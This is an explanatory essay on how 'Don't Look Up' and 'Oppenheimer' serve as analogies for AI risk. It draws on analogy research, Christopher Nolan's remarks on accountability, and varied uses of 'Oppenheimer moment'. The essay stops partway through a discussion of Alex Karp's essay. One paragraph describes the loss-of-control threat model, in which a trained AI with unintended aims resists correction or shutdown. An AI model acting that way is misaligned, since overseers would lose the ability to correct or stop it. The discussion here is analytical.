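# "Oppenheimer" and "Don't Look Up" as Analogies for the Risks of Artificial Intelligence

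## What happens in the two films, and how does a story become an analogy?

People often bring up "Don't Look Up" (2021) and "Oppenheimer" (2023) when they argue about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), though neither film is about AI. "Don't Look Up", which Adam McKay wrote and directed, is a satire in which two astronomers find a comet on course for Earth and cannot get anyone to deal with it. People debating AI use it as a picture of scientists whose warning nobody heeds. "Oppenheimer", which Christopher Nolan wrote and directed, is a biography of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the American physicist who ran the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. It gave the AI debate the phrase "Oppenheimer moment", which compares some point in the development of AI with the making of the bomb, though people use the phrase to mean rather different things.

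Both films reached such large audiences that a speaker can mention them without explaining them. "Don't Look Up" set a Netflix record for hours viewed in a single week. "Oppenheimer" took more than $980 million at the box office and won seven Academy Awards, including Best Picture. But people who cite a film tend to remember its gist, and for both films, some of the plot they forget matters to the analogy.

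### "Don't Look Up"

Kate Dibiasky, a doctoral student in astronomy, discovers a comet. Her supervisor, Randall Mindy, calculates that it will hit Earth in about six months and is big enough to cause a mass extinction. Teddy Oglethorpe, the head of the government's planetary defence office, checks the finding and takes them to the White House, where President Janie Orlean decides to "sit tight and assess".

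The astronomers then leak the news on a morning television show. The hosts treat it lightly, Dibiasky loses her temper on air and walks out, and the public barely reacts. The head of NASA, a donor to Orlean with no background in astronomy, plays down the danger. Orlean later changes her mind because she needs a distraction after newspapers report her affair with her Supreme Court nominee, and the evidence has little to do with it. She announces a mission to knock the comet off course with nuclear weapons.

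The mission launches successfully. Then Peter Isherwell, the billionaire head of the technology company BASH and another of Orlean's donors, learns that the comet contains trillions of dollars' worth of rare-earth elements, and Orlean calls the mission off. BASH plans instead to break up the comet and collect the pieces from the ocean, using technology that no independent scientist has reviewed. People forget that the government in the film does act on the warning, though late and for a bad reason, and gives up a plausible remedy already in flight once the comet looks valuable.

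The scientists don't stay united either. Orlean pushes Dibiasky and Oglethorpe aside and makes Mindy her science adviser, and for a while he promotes the mining plan on television. The public splits into people who fear the comet, people who expect jobs from it and people who deny that it exists. Once the comet is visible in the night sky, the astronomers run a campaign with the slogan "Just Look Up", and Orlean's side answers with "Don't Look Up". Russia, India and China prepare a joint deflection mission, which explodes on takeoff. BASH's attempt also fails, and the comet hits Earth.

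The plot comes close to AI once. BASH's algorithms predict how people will die, and the prediction for Orlean comes true in a scene during the closing credits. McKay uses the algorithms to joke about what technology companies know about their customers, but the danger in the story remains the comet.

Adam McKay had climate change in mind when he made *Don't Look Up*. He told The New Republic in December 2021 that he had been looking for a way to make a film about it that would reach beyond people who already agreed with the environmental movement. When he and his friend David Sirota, a journalist, were complaining about how little coverage the subject got, Sirota said offhandedly that it was as if an asteroid were about to hit Earth and "no one cares", and the idea stayed with McKay. In *'Don't Look Up' director Adam McKay talks comets, climate change* (Gohd, 2021), McKay called the film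 "a Clark Kent level disguise for the climate crisis", a reference to Superman, who passes as a civilian by putting on glasses.

McKay told The New Republic that he wrote the script in December 2019, while The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Raised in Malvern, Adam McKay keeps making us laugh from Hollywood* dates it to about 2018, three years before the film came out. Both dates fall before the COVID-19 pandemic, which many viewers thought the film was about. Mindy, an expert who has to explain a catastrophe on television, reminded them of Anthony Fauci, the doctor who became the public face of the American response. McKay told The New Republic that he had no idea who Fauci was when he wrote the part.

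The pandemic shut down preparations for filming, and McKay briefly doubted he would make the film, since so much of it had just happened. When he reread the script, he decided it was really about how "we've broken the way that we talk to each other". He thought even simple, critical information now has to come with a spin or a charming detail, because somebody makes money from the exchange. He still called climate change the inspiration, but a story about failed communication can apply to many other subjects, and McKay had originally liked Sirota's idea because it was "a big, wide-open door". Others have since applied the story to AI, including the physicist Max Tegmark in a 2023 essay.

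### "Oppenheimer"

Nolan adapted *Oppenheimer* from *American Prometheus*, a 2005 biography by Kai Bird and Martin J. Sherwin, so anyone who uses the film as a comparison is also drawing on the real events behind it.

In 1942 General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge of the Manhattan Project, picked Oppenheimer to direct its weapons laboratory. The project was the secret wartime programme, led by the United States, that built the first atomic bombs. Groves and Oppenheimer put the laboratory at Los Alamos, a remote site in New Mexico. The scientists who went there believed they were in a race with Nazi Germany. In the film one of them, Edward Teller, raises the possibility that a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, but further calculations mostly dispel this fear.

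Germany surrendered in May 1945, before anyone had a working atomic bomb, but Los Alamos kept working on one. On 16 July the US Army set off a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert, in a test that Oppenheimer had named Trinity. It exploded with the force of about 25,000 tons of TNT. On 6 August an American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima, and on 9 August another dropped a plutonium bomb of the Trinity design on Nagasaki. Oppenheimer became famous as the "father of the atomic bomb". In the film he goes to see President Harry Truman and confesses his remorse. Truman tells him that the responsibility is not his, and is irritated at having to listen to him.

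After the war Oppenheimer argued for international control of nuclear technology, under an agency that would bind all states and could inspect them. No such agency came about, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. Teller wanted to respond by building the hydrogen bomb, which gets its energy from fusion and can be vastly more powerful than a fission bomb. So did Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that had taken over the American nuclear programme. The AEC's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme. In early 1950 Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

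Strauss, who became chairman of the AEC, did not forgive him. In April and May 1954 the AEC held a four-week hearing on Oppenheimer's loyalty. Its lawyer brought up Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives of the 1930s and the lies he had told a security officer during the war to protect a friend, Haakon Chevalier. The three-man board voted two to one against him, and the AEC withdrew his security clearance, which ended his time as a government adviser. Nolan cuts between this hearing and one in 1959, at which Strauss himself loses a cabinet post, partly because a physicist testifies to his vendetta. The last scene goes back to 1947. Oppenheimer reminds Albert Einstein of the old fear that the bomb might start a chain reaction that destroyed the world, and says he believes it did.

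The episodes in "Oppenheimer" support different arguments about AI. The race with Germany can serve as an argument for building a dangerous technology quickly, before a worse government has it. The continuation of the work after Germany's defeat better suits someone who thinks such projects are hard to stop. The hearing shows an inventor who keeps his fame but loses his say over the invention. Nolan himself has linked the film to AI in interviews, but a speaker who only mentions "Oppenheimer" leaves unclear which episode they are comparing to AI.

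### What people mean by AI risk

"AI risk" covers everything from biased hiring software to human extinction. People who use these two films as analogies mostly have the severe risks in mind, and it helps to separate two of them. Misuse is harm that somebody does on purpose with an AI system, as when a criminal uses it to break into a hospital's computers or a small group uses it to learn how to make a pathogen. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. The worry about loss of control arises because developers train a modern system instead of writing its behaviour rule by rule. They adjust it until its outputs score well, but a system that scores well may still have picked up aims they did not intend. A system is unlikely to achieve any aim once somebody switches it off, so a capable enough system with the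 wrong aim would have a reason to resist correction. The worry is greatest for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, because people might be unable to foresee what it would do or to stop it. Researchers disagree widely about how likely any of this is. Restricting who may use a system helps against misuse, but does much less if the developers themselves cannot control it. So a comparison that fits one of these dangers may be useless for the other.

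### How an analogy works

McKay's film is an allegory, a story whose events stand for something the story does not name. It becomes an analogy when someone names what the events stand for and claims that the two cases correspond. The familiar case, here a film or the history behind it, is the source, and the case it is supposed to explain is the target. The mapping is the list of which part of the source corresponds to which part of the target.

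The standard psychological account of mapping comes from Gentner (1983). *Structure-Mapping* calls the source the "base" and argues that an analogy carries over relations between things, not their attributes, so a good analogy does not need many shared features. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something. It doesn't matter whether both are cylindrical or that only the reservoir is full of water. In Gentner's notation, an attribute takes one argument, as in LARGE(x), and a relation takes two or more, as in COLLIDE(x, y).

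Not every relation carries over either. In the comparison between the atom and the solar system, the sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet. People transfer the difference in mass (the nucleus is heavier than the electron) but not the difference in temperature. Gentner argues that this is because mass belongs to a connected system. Together with attraction and distance, it explains why planets go round the sun, and if the planet were heavier, the sun would circle it. Temperature plays no part in this. Her systematicity principle is that a relation connected to others by links such as cause is more likely to transfer than an isolated one.

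The central turn of "Don't Look Up" comes out like this in her notation:

```
CAUSE [ PROFIT-FROM (magnate, comet), CANCEL (president, mission) ]
```

Anyone who applies the film to another subject has to fill each of these slots and show that the same causal link holds. It is easy to find a rich executive with political friends for almost any subject, but harder to show that a remedy was under way, that it would probably have worked, and that somebody stopped it because of the executive's stake.

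People also use analogies to make predictions. Once they have lined up two cases, they tend to infer that whatever belongs to the source and has no counterpart yet will also appear in the target. *Analogy*, an encyclopedia entry (Gentner, 2025), says that nothing guarantees such inferences. The mapping should be consistent, and the inferences should fit what people already know about the target and be relevant to the goal, if there is one. The entry also says that comparing cases makes their shared structure easier to notice and to apply to a new case. McKay reported a similar experience. He wrote his script about the climate, then reread it after watching a pandemic and saw a more general story about broken communication.

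Whether a film comes to mind is a separate question from whether it fits. Gentner's entry reports an experiment by Trench and Minervino (2015) that used popular films the participants had seen, including "Jurassic Park." The researchers gave participants situations whose underlying structure matched a film's and asked for a persuasive analogy. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of participants recalled and used the film, compared with 30% when the resemblance was only structural. Experts in a field are better at spotting purely structural matches, and surface and structure often go together in ordinary life, so a surface match is some evidence of a structural one. Still, the fact that people thinking about AI companies are reminded of a story about brilliant scientists in a secretive laboratory is weak evidence that the causes and effects match.

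Psychologists have explained how people draw analogies, but have said less about how analogies affect decisions. The usual reference on that is *Analogies at War* (1992), by the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong, a study of how American officials reasoned their way into the Vietnam War in 1965. They compared Vietnam with Korea, with the appeasement of Hitler at Munich and with the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu. Khong argued that officials used these analogies to think, and not just to justify decisions they had already made, as some historians had held. Officials used an analogy to judge what kind of situation they faced, what was at stake, what they should do, how likely that was to succeed, whether it was morally right and what dangers came with it. Anyone who accepted the comparison with Korea or Dien Bien Phu had therefore accepted most of a policy. Korea suggested that America could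 repel an invasion if it did not provoke China into joining the war, and Khong thinks this helps explain why President Johnson's government escalated step by step. George Ball, the official who argued hardest against escalation, preferred the comparison with Dien Bien Phu, which implied that the Americans would lose as the French had.

Two people can take opposite lessons from the same history, so the source of an analogy does not by itself determine the advice drawn from it. When The New Republic asked McKay about technology that removes carbon dioxide from the air, he said that the world would need "a Manhattan Project times a million". He was using the bomb programme as an example of what a government can do when it commits to a goal. In most talk of an "Oppenheimer moment", the programme is closer to a warning.

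Gentner and Khong together suggest three questions to ask when someone uses either film as an analogy: which correspondences hold, which fail, and what action the comparison is meant to support. A failed correspondence matters only if the case for that action depends on it. It is irrelevant that a comet is made of ice and rock and an AI system of software, but it would matter a great deal if the comet's arrival were certain and the AI disaster were not.

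The two films also differ as evidence. Officials in 1945 and 1954 did most of what they do in "Oppenheimer", so the film's history is at least one real case, although Nolan chose what to show of it. McKay invented President Orlean's decision to cancel the mission in "Don't Look Up". His film can make a kind of failure easy to picture and give it a name, but evidence of how often governments fail that way has to come from the target of the analogy, AI.

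Climate change, which McKay meant the comet to represent, is a fair first test of the analogy. Several correspondences hold up well. Scientists gave a warning that was broadly right, many politicians depend on donors who would rather not hear it, and news programmes have often given it little prominence. McKay told The New Republic that the cancelled mission corresponds to the late 1970s, when oil companies knew about the warming and briefly seemed ready to act, until "the profit motive had to rear its head". This match is looser than the others, because in the film a government abandons its own mission to please a donor, while in McKay's account the companies themselves turn back, but in both cases profit stops a remedy.

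Other parts of the analogy fail in ways that affect what to do. Nobody made the comet, but nearly everybody burns the fuels that cause warming, so cutting emissions requires changes from ordinary voters as well as magnates. The comet will either kill almost everyone, on a date that Mindy can calculate, or miss. Warming happens gradually, so a partial remedy still helps, and no single launch would fix it.

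The obvious lesson of the plot is to fly the mission and keep investors away from it. McKay's advice about the climate is different. He told The New Republic that people would have to start chaining themselves to refinery gates, and in 2025, according to Reuters Institute's *'Don’t Look Up' director calls for urgency in climate change coverage*, he urged journalists to use more alarming language and put the climate in their headlines. He may well be right, but his advice does not follow from the plot. Dibiasky's alarm on live television moves almost nobody, and the "Just Look Up" campaign comes too late to save anyone. A viewer who knew only the plot could as easily conclude that alarm backfires.

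## What did Christopher Nolan say about AI?

Most of what people quote from Nolan about AI comes from a panel in New York in July 2023, held after a preview screening a few days before "Oppenheimer" opened. The other panelists were Kai Bird, who co-wrote the biography behind the film, the physicists Kip Thorne and Carlo Rovelli, and Thom Mason, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory. Chuck Todd, who then hosted NBC's political programme "Meet the Press", moderated.

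The panel almost certainly took place on Saturday 15 July, although Quartz dated it to 17 July and reported that members of the cast took part. NBCUniversal, which released the film, gives the 15 July date and names no actors on the panel in *Christopher Nolan Tells the Story of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2023). NBC News' *EXCLUSIVE INTERVIEWS WITH SENS. TAMMY DUCKWORTH & DAN SULLIVAN* (2023), a press release of 14 July, lists excerpts from a Saturday panel among the items for that Sunday's "Meet the Press", so the panel can't have been on Monday 17 July. Quartz may have confused the panel with the film's New York premiere, which was planned for 17 July but cancelled because of the actors' strike, according to a photo caption in Becker (2023), *‘Oppenheimer’ a warning to world on AI, says director Nolan*.

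The strike also affected what Nolan talked about. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, called it on Thursday 13 July, joining the screenwriters of the Writers Guild of America (WGA), who were already on strike. The two unions had not struck together since 1960. Much of the dispute was about pay, but it was also about AI. The WGA wanted the studios to agree that AI would not write or rewrite scripts, according to CGTN's *Director Chris Nolan warns of AI reaching its 'Oppenheimer moment'* (2023).

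### The New York panel

Den of Geek's *Christopher Nolan*, by a reporter who attended, has the fullest account. Nolan first brought up AI by relaying what others had told him. He said that leading researchers in the field "literally refer to this as their 'Oppenheimer moment'" and were looking to Oppenheimer's story to ask what responsibilities scientists have when they develop technologies that may have unintended consequences.

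Todd asked whether people in Silicon Valley were really discussing the lessons of Oppenheimer. "I mean, they say that they do," Nolan answered, failing to suppress a chuckle, and several people in the room laughed too. He conceded that it was helpful for the subject to be discussed at all. *AI Innovators Are in the Middle of Their Own “Oppenheimer Moment”*, Weiss's report from the same event, also quotes him as saying that Oppenheimer's story does not offer "any easy answers". He thought it could serve as a cautionary tale and make people pause and ask who is accountable.

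Nolan had been just as wary of simple lessons in May, when Mecklin (2023) interviewed him for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine that Manhattan Project veterans founded. He called Oppenheimer "the ultimate Rorschach test" and said that anyone who claimed to find simple answers in the story was ignoring parts of it. He also told Mecklin, "I don't make films to send a message", which sets his aim apart from McKay's in "Don't Look Up".

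Later in the panel, Todd asked what Silicon Valley should take away from "Oppenheimer". Nolan answered, "the concept of accountability". He said he did not want to turn the evening into a discussion of the strikes, but that the arguments about AI in Hollywood came down to the same principle, that people who innovate with technology have to remain accountable for it.

He then complained about how companies use the word "algorithm", which means a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem. Nolan said they had been using it for 15 years without understanding, in any mathematical sense, what an algorithm does. The physicists beside him did understand, he said, but people in his own business "just don't want to take responsibility for whatever that algorithm does". He didn't say which algorithms he meant, but the software that streaming services use to recommend programmes is a likely candidate.

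His most famous lines came next. "Applied to A.I. that's a terrifying possibility," he said, repeating "terrifying". In context, "that" refers to the refusal to take responsibility. He said AI systems would go into the defence infrastructure, and ultimately "they'll be in charge of nuclear weapons". If we let people say that the AI is a separate entity from whoever wields it, programs it or puts it into use, he said, "then we're doomed". Nolan was frightened by the thought of generals and weapons makers using the excuse he had heard from people in the film business.

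Bird took a different lesson from the same history. Weiss reports that Bird hoped the film would start a conversation about the need for scientists to advise society as public intellectuals. That point relates more to the 1954 hearing, while Nolan's relates more to the work at Los Alamos.

### AI as an excuse

Nolan had made the same argument at greater length in an interview with WIRED. The interview came out before the panel, as the Indian site DailyO had covered it by 21 June. Nolan told WIRED that people had been tiptoeing around the dangers of AI in weapons for years, and that the media had started to worry only when AI threatened journalists' livelihoods.

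SlashFilm's *Christopher Nolan Says Oppenheimer Is A 'Cautionary Tale' For AI Researchers* quotes Nolan as saying that the atomic bomb is "in a class of its own" among technologies that have changed and endangered the world. He said the issue with AI is simply that companies use algorithms, and now AI, "as a means of evading responsibility for their actions".

Christopher Nolan said the biggest danger of AI is that people attribute "godlike characteristics" to it and so avoid responsibility for how they use it (Thiessen, *Christopher Nolan Reveals His Thoughts On The Dangers Of AI*). He worried that talk of all-powerful AI gives every user this excuse, "militarily, socioeconomically, whatever". For example, a bank might tell a customer that an algorithm turned down their loan. The bank chose the software, decided what it should optimise and could overrule it, but the customer has nobody to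 argue with. The excuse gets stronger as people think more highly of the machine, because clerks can hardly be expected to overrule something they believe knows better than any human.

On Nolan's view, even sincere warnings about superintelligence could do harm, because they describe a machine with something like godlike abilities and so draw attention away from the company that built it. People who give these warnings could answer that they are blaming the company for building something it may be unable to control. But Nolan's objection applies to an executive who talks about AI as a force of nature while selling it.

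### How the phrase became Nolan's own

Variety, the film trade paper, reported the panel, and other outlets took their quotations from it. Rolling Stone UK's *Christopher Nolan warns that AI is reaching an ‘Oppenheimer moment’* opens by attributing to Nolan the claim that AI is reaching its Oppenheimer moment, but later quotes him correctly as saying that researchers use the phrase. GameSpot's *Chris Nolan Talks "Terrifying Possibilities" Of AI* left out the researchers and wrote that Nolan had drawn the comparison. CGTN described him as warning that the AI boom is "terrifying". Den of Geek's article is careful about who said what, but in its headline Nolan declares that we are living in an "Oppenheimer Moment".

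Nolan had talked about researchers having their Oppenheimer moment, but in the headlines it is AI that reaches its Oppenheimer moment. That doesn't work very well as an analogy. Oppenheimer was a person with a decision to make, so his counterpart is the researchers, and AI, if it corresponds to anything, corresponds to the bomb. The rewording also loses the question of what scientists owe the public. A reader of the headlines would picture a technology approaching some threshold by itself, and Nolan had complained in WIRED about that way of talking.

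Some reports departed further from Nolan's remarks. Madhyamam's *Nolan warns against rapidly advancing AI at 'Oppenheimer' screening* reported that he was concerned about the speed of AI's progress, but neither Den of Geek nor Weiss reports him mentioning this. Quartz wrote that the experts he had talked to were "petrified" of AI getting out of hand, but in the much milder quotation it then gives, they look to Oppenheimer's story for guidance on how science, technology, government and society should relate to one another. The reports also differ slightly on what the researchers were looking to. Den of Geek and Weiss, both reporting from the event, have "his story", while Rolling Stone UK and CGTN have "history".

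The warning in the press had some basis in Nolan's own words. In an interview that AFP published on 20 July, he called the story of the bomb a "warning" to a world grappling with AI, according to Becker. In the same interview, which Inquirer Entertainment ran as *‘Oppenheimer’ a warning to world on AI, says director Christopher Nolan* (2023), he said that much of the anguish around technology in our imagination comes from Oppenheimer. But he kept attributing the phrase "Oppenheimer moment" to others. In August he told the radio programme Fresh Air that "a lot of the researchers in AI talk about this as their Oppenheimer moment", as Michigan Public (2023) reported, and followed it with nearly the same question about scientists' responsibilities.

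The line was still circulating three years later. On 31 July 2026, *Quote of the day by The Odyssey director Chris Nolan* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presented it on the technology site TechRadar. This version mentioned the researchers again, but the headline had them referring to "the present moment", as if Nolan had been talking about 2026. It also said the line put into perspective "the scale of change AI will bring", though Nolan had been talking about responsibility. The summary under the headline has him comparing the emergence of AI to the early testing that led to the bomb.

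It is harder to establish whether AI researchers used the phrase before Nolan reported it. Quartz traces its first application to AI to a keynote speech, "The Oppenheimer Moment", that the American software engineer Alan Cooper gave in Australia in February 2018. Cooper meant the moment when designers realise that people have used their product in ways they never wanted, or that their algorithms may be racist even though they themselves are not. The historian Yuval Noah Harari used the phrase about AI in June 2023, a month before the panel. Neither is an AI researcher, so their use of it doesn't confirm Nolan's account, and he named nobody in the remarks that Den of Geek, Weiss and Michigan Public quote.

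Nolan's account is still plausible. Scientists he met would naturally make such comparisons to a director with a film about Oppenheimer coming out, though some may have used the phrase because of the film. Quartz noted that several technology experts had adopted it since Nolan began promoting "Oppenheimer" in 2022. His remark is therefore decent evidence that some researchers talked this way to him, but weak evidence that the phrase was common among them before he started asking.

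### From the awards to "The Odyssey"

In the autumn of 2023, after the film came out, Nolan received an award in Washington from the Federation of American Scientists, which J. Robert Oppenheimer helped found. *Christopher Nolan on the Promise and Peril of Technology (2023)*, an interview in The Atlantic, reports that he sparred briefly onstage with Republican senator Todd Young over the regulation of AI.

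In July 2026, when he was promoting his film of "The Odyssey", Nolan was president of the Directors Guild of America, and his remarks were mostly about the film industry. The Straits Times' *People ‘disdain’ AI, says The Odyssey director Christopher Nolan* quotes him as saying that he had never seen a technology that investors and technology companies adopted so successfully and "the public has so thoroughly rejected". He pointed to young people, who he said had coined the term "AI slop" for the AI-generated material that fills social media. He expected AI to provide useful "imaging tools", but called the idea that it would replace human beings and their creativity wholesale "a nonsense". He had also been open to such tools in 2023, when he told the New York panel that AI was already powerful in visual effects.

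*Christopher Nolan Says AI Is Hitting at 'Exactly the Wrong Time'* (Lindsay, 2026) reports that Nolan praised the practical ingenuity of two young directors, Kane Parsons and Curry Barker. *Christopher Nolan defends human creativity over AI ahead of The Odyssey release* (Lopez, 2026) reports that he disagreed with his lead actor, Matt Damon, over whether "The Odyssey" would be the last film of its kind. These remarks are about art and jobs, and his optimism there is weak evidence of what he thinks of AI in weapons.

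In an interview, the French YouTuber Hugo Travers asked Nolan whether AI might be a Trojan horse, a gift that turns into something darker once people have let it in. In *Режисер фільму «Одіссея» Крістофер Нолан називає штучний інтелект очевидним «троянським конем»*, a report in Ukrainian, Сизов (2026) writes that Nolan laughed and said everyone knows the Greeks are inside this one, and later added that the horse is made of glass. Nolan thought the public's scepticism was healthy, and wanted people to be as sceptical about the motives of those offering AI as about AI itself. He did not specify what the threat was.

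### Accountability or loss of control?

Judging by these quotations, Nolan seems to worry more that people will use AI to avoid blame than that AI will escape human control. He talked about responsibility in WIRED, on the panel and on Fresh Air, and in 2026 he was still asking about the motives of the people behind the technology. His prediction that AI systems will be "in charge of nuclear weapons" sounds the most like a warning about loss of control, but he went straight on to say that people would use the AI as an excuse and that we are doomed if we let them. He ended by calling for people to answer for what they do "with the tools that they have".

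Someone who fears loss of control would object to the word "tools". They might think an advanced AI could really be a separate entity in the sense that matters, and that making its owner liable would not help the owner switch it off. Accountability can still prevent some harm. An officer who knows he will have to answer for a launch has a reason not to leave the decision to software, and a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to test more. Accountability does much less when developers sincerely believe their system is safe, and punishing them after a nuclear war would do little good. Nolan's remedy therefore suits misuse and carelessness, but only partly covers loss of control.

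This evidence is limited because it consists of short answers to journalists, mostly from people promoting a film, and none of them shows Nolan rejecting the idea that AI could escape control. The "unintended consequences" in the researchers' question could easily include that. The film also has a closer parallel to that danger in the scientists' fear of setting fire to the atmosphere. Nolan told Mecklin he was struck that they went ahead with the Trinity test without completely ruling it out. Many people who fear superintelligence think AI companies are also gambling with everyone's life, but neither Den of Geek nor Weiss reports Nolan applying the parallel to AI.

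The episode Nolan used doesn't fit his principle neatly, because in the film Truman takes the responsibility off Oppenheimer. Nolan's panel remark covers whoever programs an AI, puts it into use or wields it, so by the same reasoning both Oppenheimer and Truman would be accountable. The remark doesn't settle how to divide the blame between them, and a company that sells AI to an army could still blame the general.

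## What have people meant by an "Oppenheimer moment" for AI?

Nolan used the comparison to call for accountability. Others have used it to call for a treaty or for more weapons, often without saying which part of Oppenheimer's life they had in mind. Most uses refer to one of four things: remorse or responsibility among the people who make AI, a last chance to regulate it, a call to build AI weapons before an enemy does, or the alarm of researchers who think their own industry could kill everyone.

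### Comparisons made before the film

The best-known early comparison dates from the summer of 2019, days after Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. In *The ChatGPT king isn’t worried, but he knows you might be*, a New York Times profile of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Metz describes a dinner at which Altman compared the company with the Manhattan Project. Altman called the bomb programme a "project on the scale of OpenAI — the level of ambition we aspire to", according to Fox Business' *Sam Altman compares powerful AI research to dawn of nuclear warfare*.

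The Times published this remark on 31 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, when it could easily be taken as a comment about chatbots. Shortly before "Oppenheimer" opened, the historian Jennet Conant described Altman in the Californian magazine Alta as comparing the bomb project with GPT-4, a model that didn't exist when he made the remark in 2019.

Altman meant the comparison mainly as a measure of ambition. *Sam Altman compared the scale of OpenAI with the Manhattan Project* (2023) reports that he also paraphrased Oppenheimer to explain why AI had to go ahead despite the risks, though he wondered aloud, "Am I doing something good? Or really bad?" New York Magazine's *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023) gives his paraphrase as "Technology happens because it's possible", and adds that he liked to tell reporters he shared a birthday with Oppenheimer. He saw the film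 that summer and complained on Twitter that he had hoped it would "inspire a generation of kids to be physicists" but that it had "missed the mark". The magazine pointed out that Altman knew Oppenheimer's story too well to have expected a cheerful film. Benzinga's *Sam Altman Compares OpenAI To The Manhattan Project* reports that he compared advanced AI with the atomic bomb again in 2025, on the comedian Theo Von's podcast.

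When people asked Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer: "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it." On 1 May 2023, the Times reported that he had left Google, was worried about AI and no longer said this. *‘The Godfather of AI’ Quits Google and Warns of Danger Ahead*, a blog post by someone who had written for years about an "Oppenheimer Principle", called the moment "piquant". Hinton still gave the Times another excuse, which he called "the normal excuse": "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (reported in Fortune, 2023).

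Neither Altman nor Hinton used the words "Oppenheimer moment" in these remarks. But two of the best-known people in AI were thinking about Oppenheimer before Nolan's New York panel, which makes it easier to believe Nolan's claim that researchers talked to him this way. Both had also taken from Oppenheimer the idea that a technology will arrive whether or not any one person decides to build it.

### Remorse and responsibility

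By the time he left Google, Hinton wanted companies to stop scaling up their systems until they understood whether they could control them. PC Gamer saw "obvious parallels to Oppenheimer's regret", but noted that Oppenheimer had second thoughts only after the bomb had been developed and used. This difference matters because a scientist who has regrets early may still be able to change what happens.

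Conant made a similar point about timing. In June 1945, she wrote, Oppenheimer told Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political and military problems the bomb raised. He also forbade the physicist Leo Szilard to circulate a petition at Los Alamos giving the government the scientists' views. Within a month of the bombings he regretted this and began pressing the Truman administration for international control, but by then the government had the bomb and could do without his advice. Conant thought Altman and other technology leaders should note how quickly that happened.

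For Conant, the lesson is to speak up while you still have some influence. That doesn't specify what an AI developer should say or do. A developer following it might lobby for regulation, delay a product or resign. Hinton's "normal excuse" is also a problem for anyone who relies on the conscience of individual scientists. If somebody else really would have done the work, a scientist who refuses may only delay it, and the useful question is how to get everyone to hold back at once.

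### A last chance to regulate

Alexander Schallenberg, then Austria's foreign minister, used the phrase in addressing governments on 29 April 2024. He was opening a conference in Vienna on autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little or no human oversight. The Star's *AI faces its ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ during killer robot arms race* (2024) reported that he said, "This is the Oppenheimer Moment of our generation." Arms Control Association's *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation* quotes his next sentence as "The preventative window for such action is closing." He complained that technology was moving "with racing speed" while politics lagged behind, and Scientific American's *We Cannot Cede Control of Weapons to Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as saying "we cannot let this moment pass without taking action".

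He had some reason to hurry. The Star reported that such weapons were already spreading, including in Ukraine and Gaza, and that algorithms and drones were helping military planners decide whether to hit a target. It warned that armies might soon leave that decision to the machines. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty on these weapons, counted 144 states at the conference and called it the biggest gathering on the subject outside the United Nations.

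According to Dawn, the organisers' closing summary also called this "our generation's 'Oppenheimer moment'", in which geopolitical tensions threatened to lead a scientific breakthrough "down a very dangerous path". The final statement committed the group to work for "an international legal instrument to regulate autonomous weapons systems". States can agree to seek such a treaty without accepting any limit on the weapons they have.

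The Star explained the reference by saying that Oppenheimer helped invent the bomb and then campaigned for controls on nuclear arms. On that reading, Schallenberg meant a moment that Oppenheimer missed. Oppenheimer began his campaign after Hiroshima and it failed, while Schallenberg wanted rules before fully autonomous weapons became common. Schallenberg was also addressing states, so in his version the people who have to act are Truman's counterparts, the politicians who decide what armies may do, and the scientists' feelings hardly matter.

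A treaty of this kind could help with the problem that worried Nolan. Scientific American asked whom we would hold responsible if a computer decided to fire and got it wrong, and governments could agree that a named commander must make every such decision. Such a treaty would do little about a civilian AI system that its own developers couldn't control.

### A call to build

Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, used the phrase to argue for making AI weapons. His essay *Our Oppenheimer Moment* (Karp, 2023), which the New York Times published on 25 July, four days after the film opened, never mentions the film, but others linked the two. *Not everyone is against A.I. weapons research* (Ashkenas, 2023), the newsletter that introduced the essay to Times readers, began with a packed late-night screening of "Oppenheimer",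 and Fortune (2023) called Karp the latest of many, including Nolan, to compare AI with nuclear weapons.

Karp starts with Oppenheimer's appointment in 1942 and credits him with "a bias toward action and inquiry". He quotes Oppenheimer's remark about "technically sweet" problems from his security hearing, including the part Hinton used to leave out, which says that people argue about what to do with an invention only after they have succeeded in making it, and that this was how it went with the atomic bomb. He also quotes Oppenheimer's 1947 statement that the physicists "have known sin". Karp says computing has reached a similar crossroads, where we must choose between reining in or halting the most advanced AI and allowing "more unfettered experimentation" with a technology that could shape this century's international politics as nuclear arms shaped the last one's.

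He concedes that even the engineers who build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do not know how or why they work, and that the models have improved at a startling rate. One example that impressed him was GPT-4's plan for stacking a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. He calls fears about AI "not unjustified", since this software can make lethal weapons possible. He also wants regulation to put "moats and guardrails" around the ability of AI programs to connect themselves to electrical grids, defence networks or air traffic control, and he wants engineers to make sure the machine stays "subordinate to its creator".

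But he thinks halting development would be a mistake, mainly because America's adversaries "will proceed". He draws on Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied how states use threats and held that "the power to hurt is bargaining power". Karp concludes that a country without the best weapons, and without a credible threat to use them, can't negotiate effectively, and that a lasting peace often depends on being visibly ready for war.

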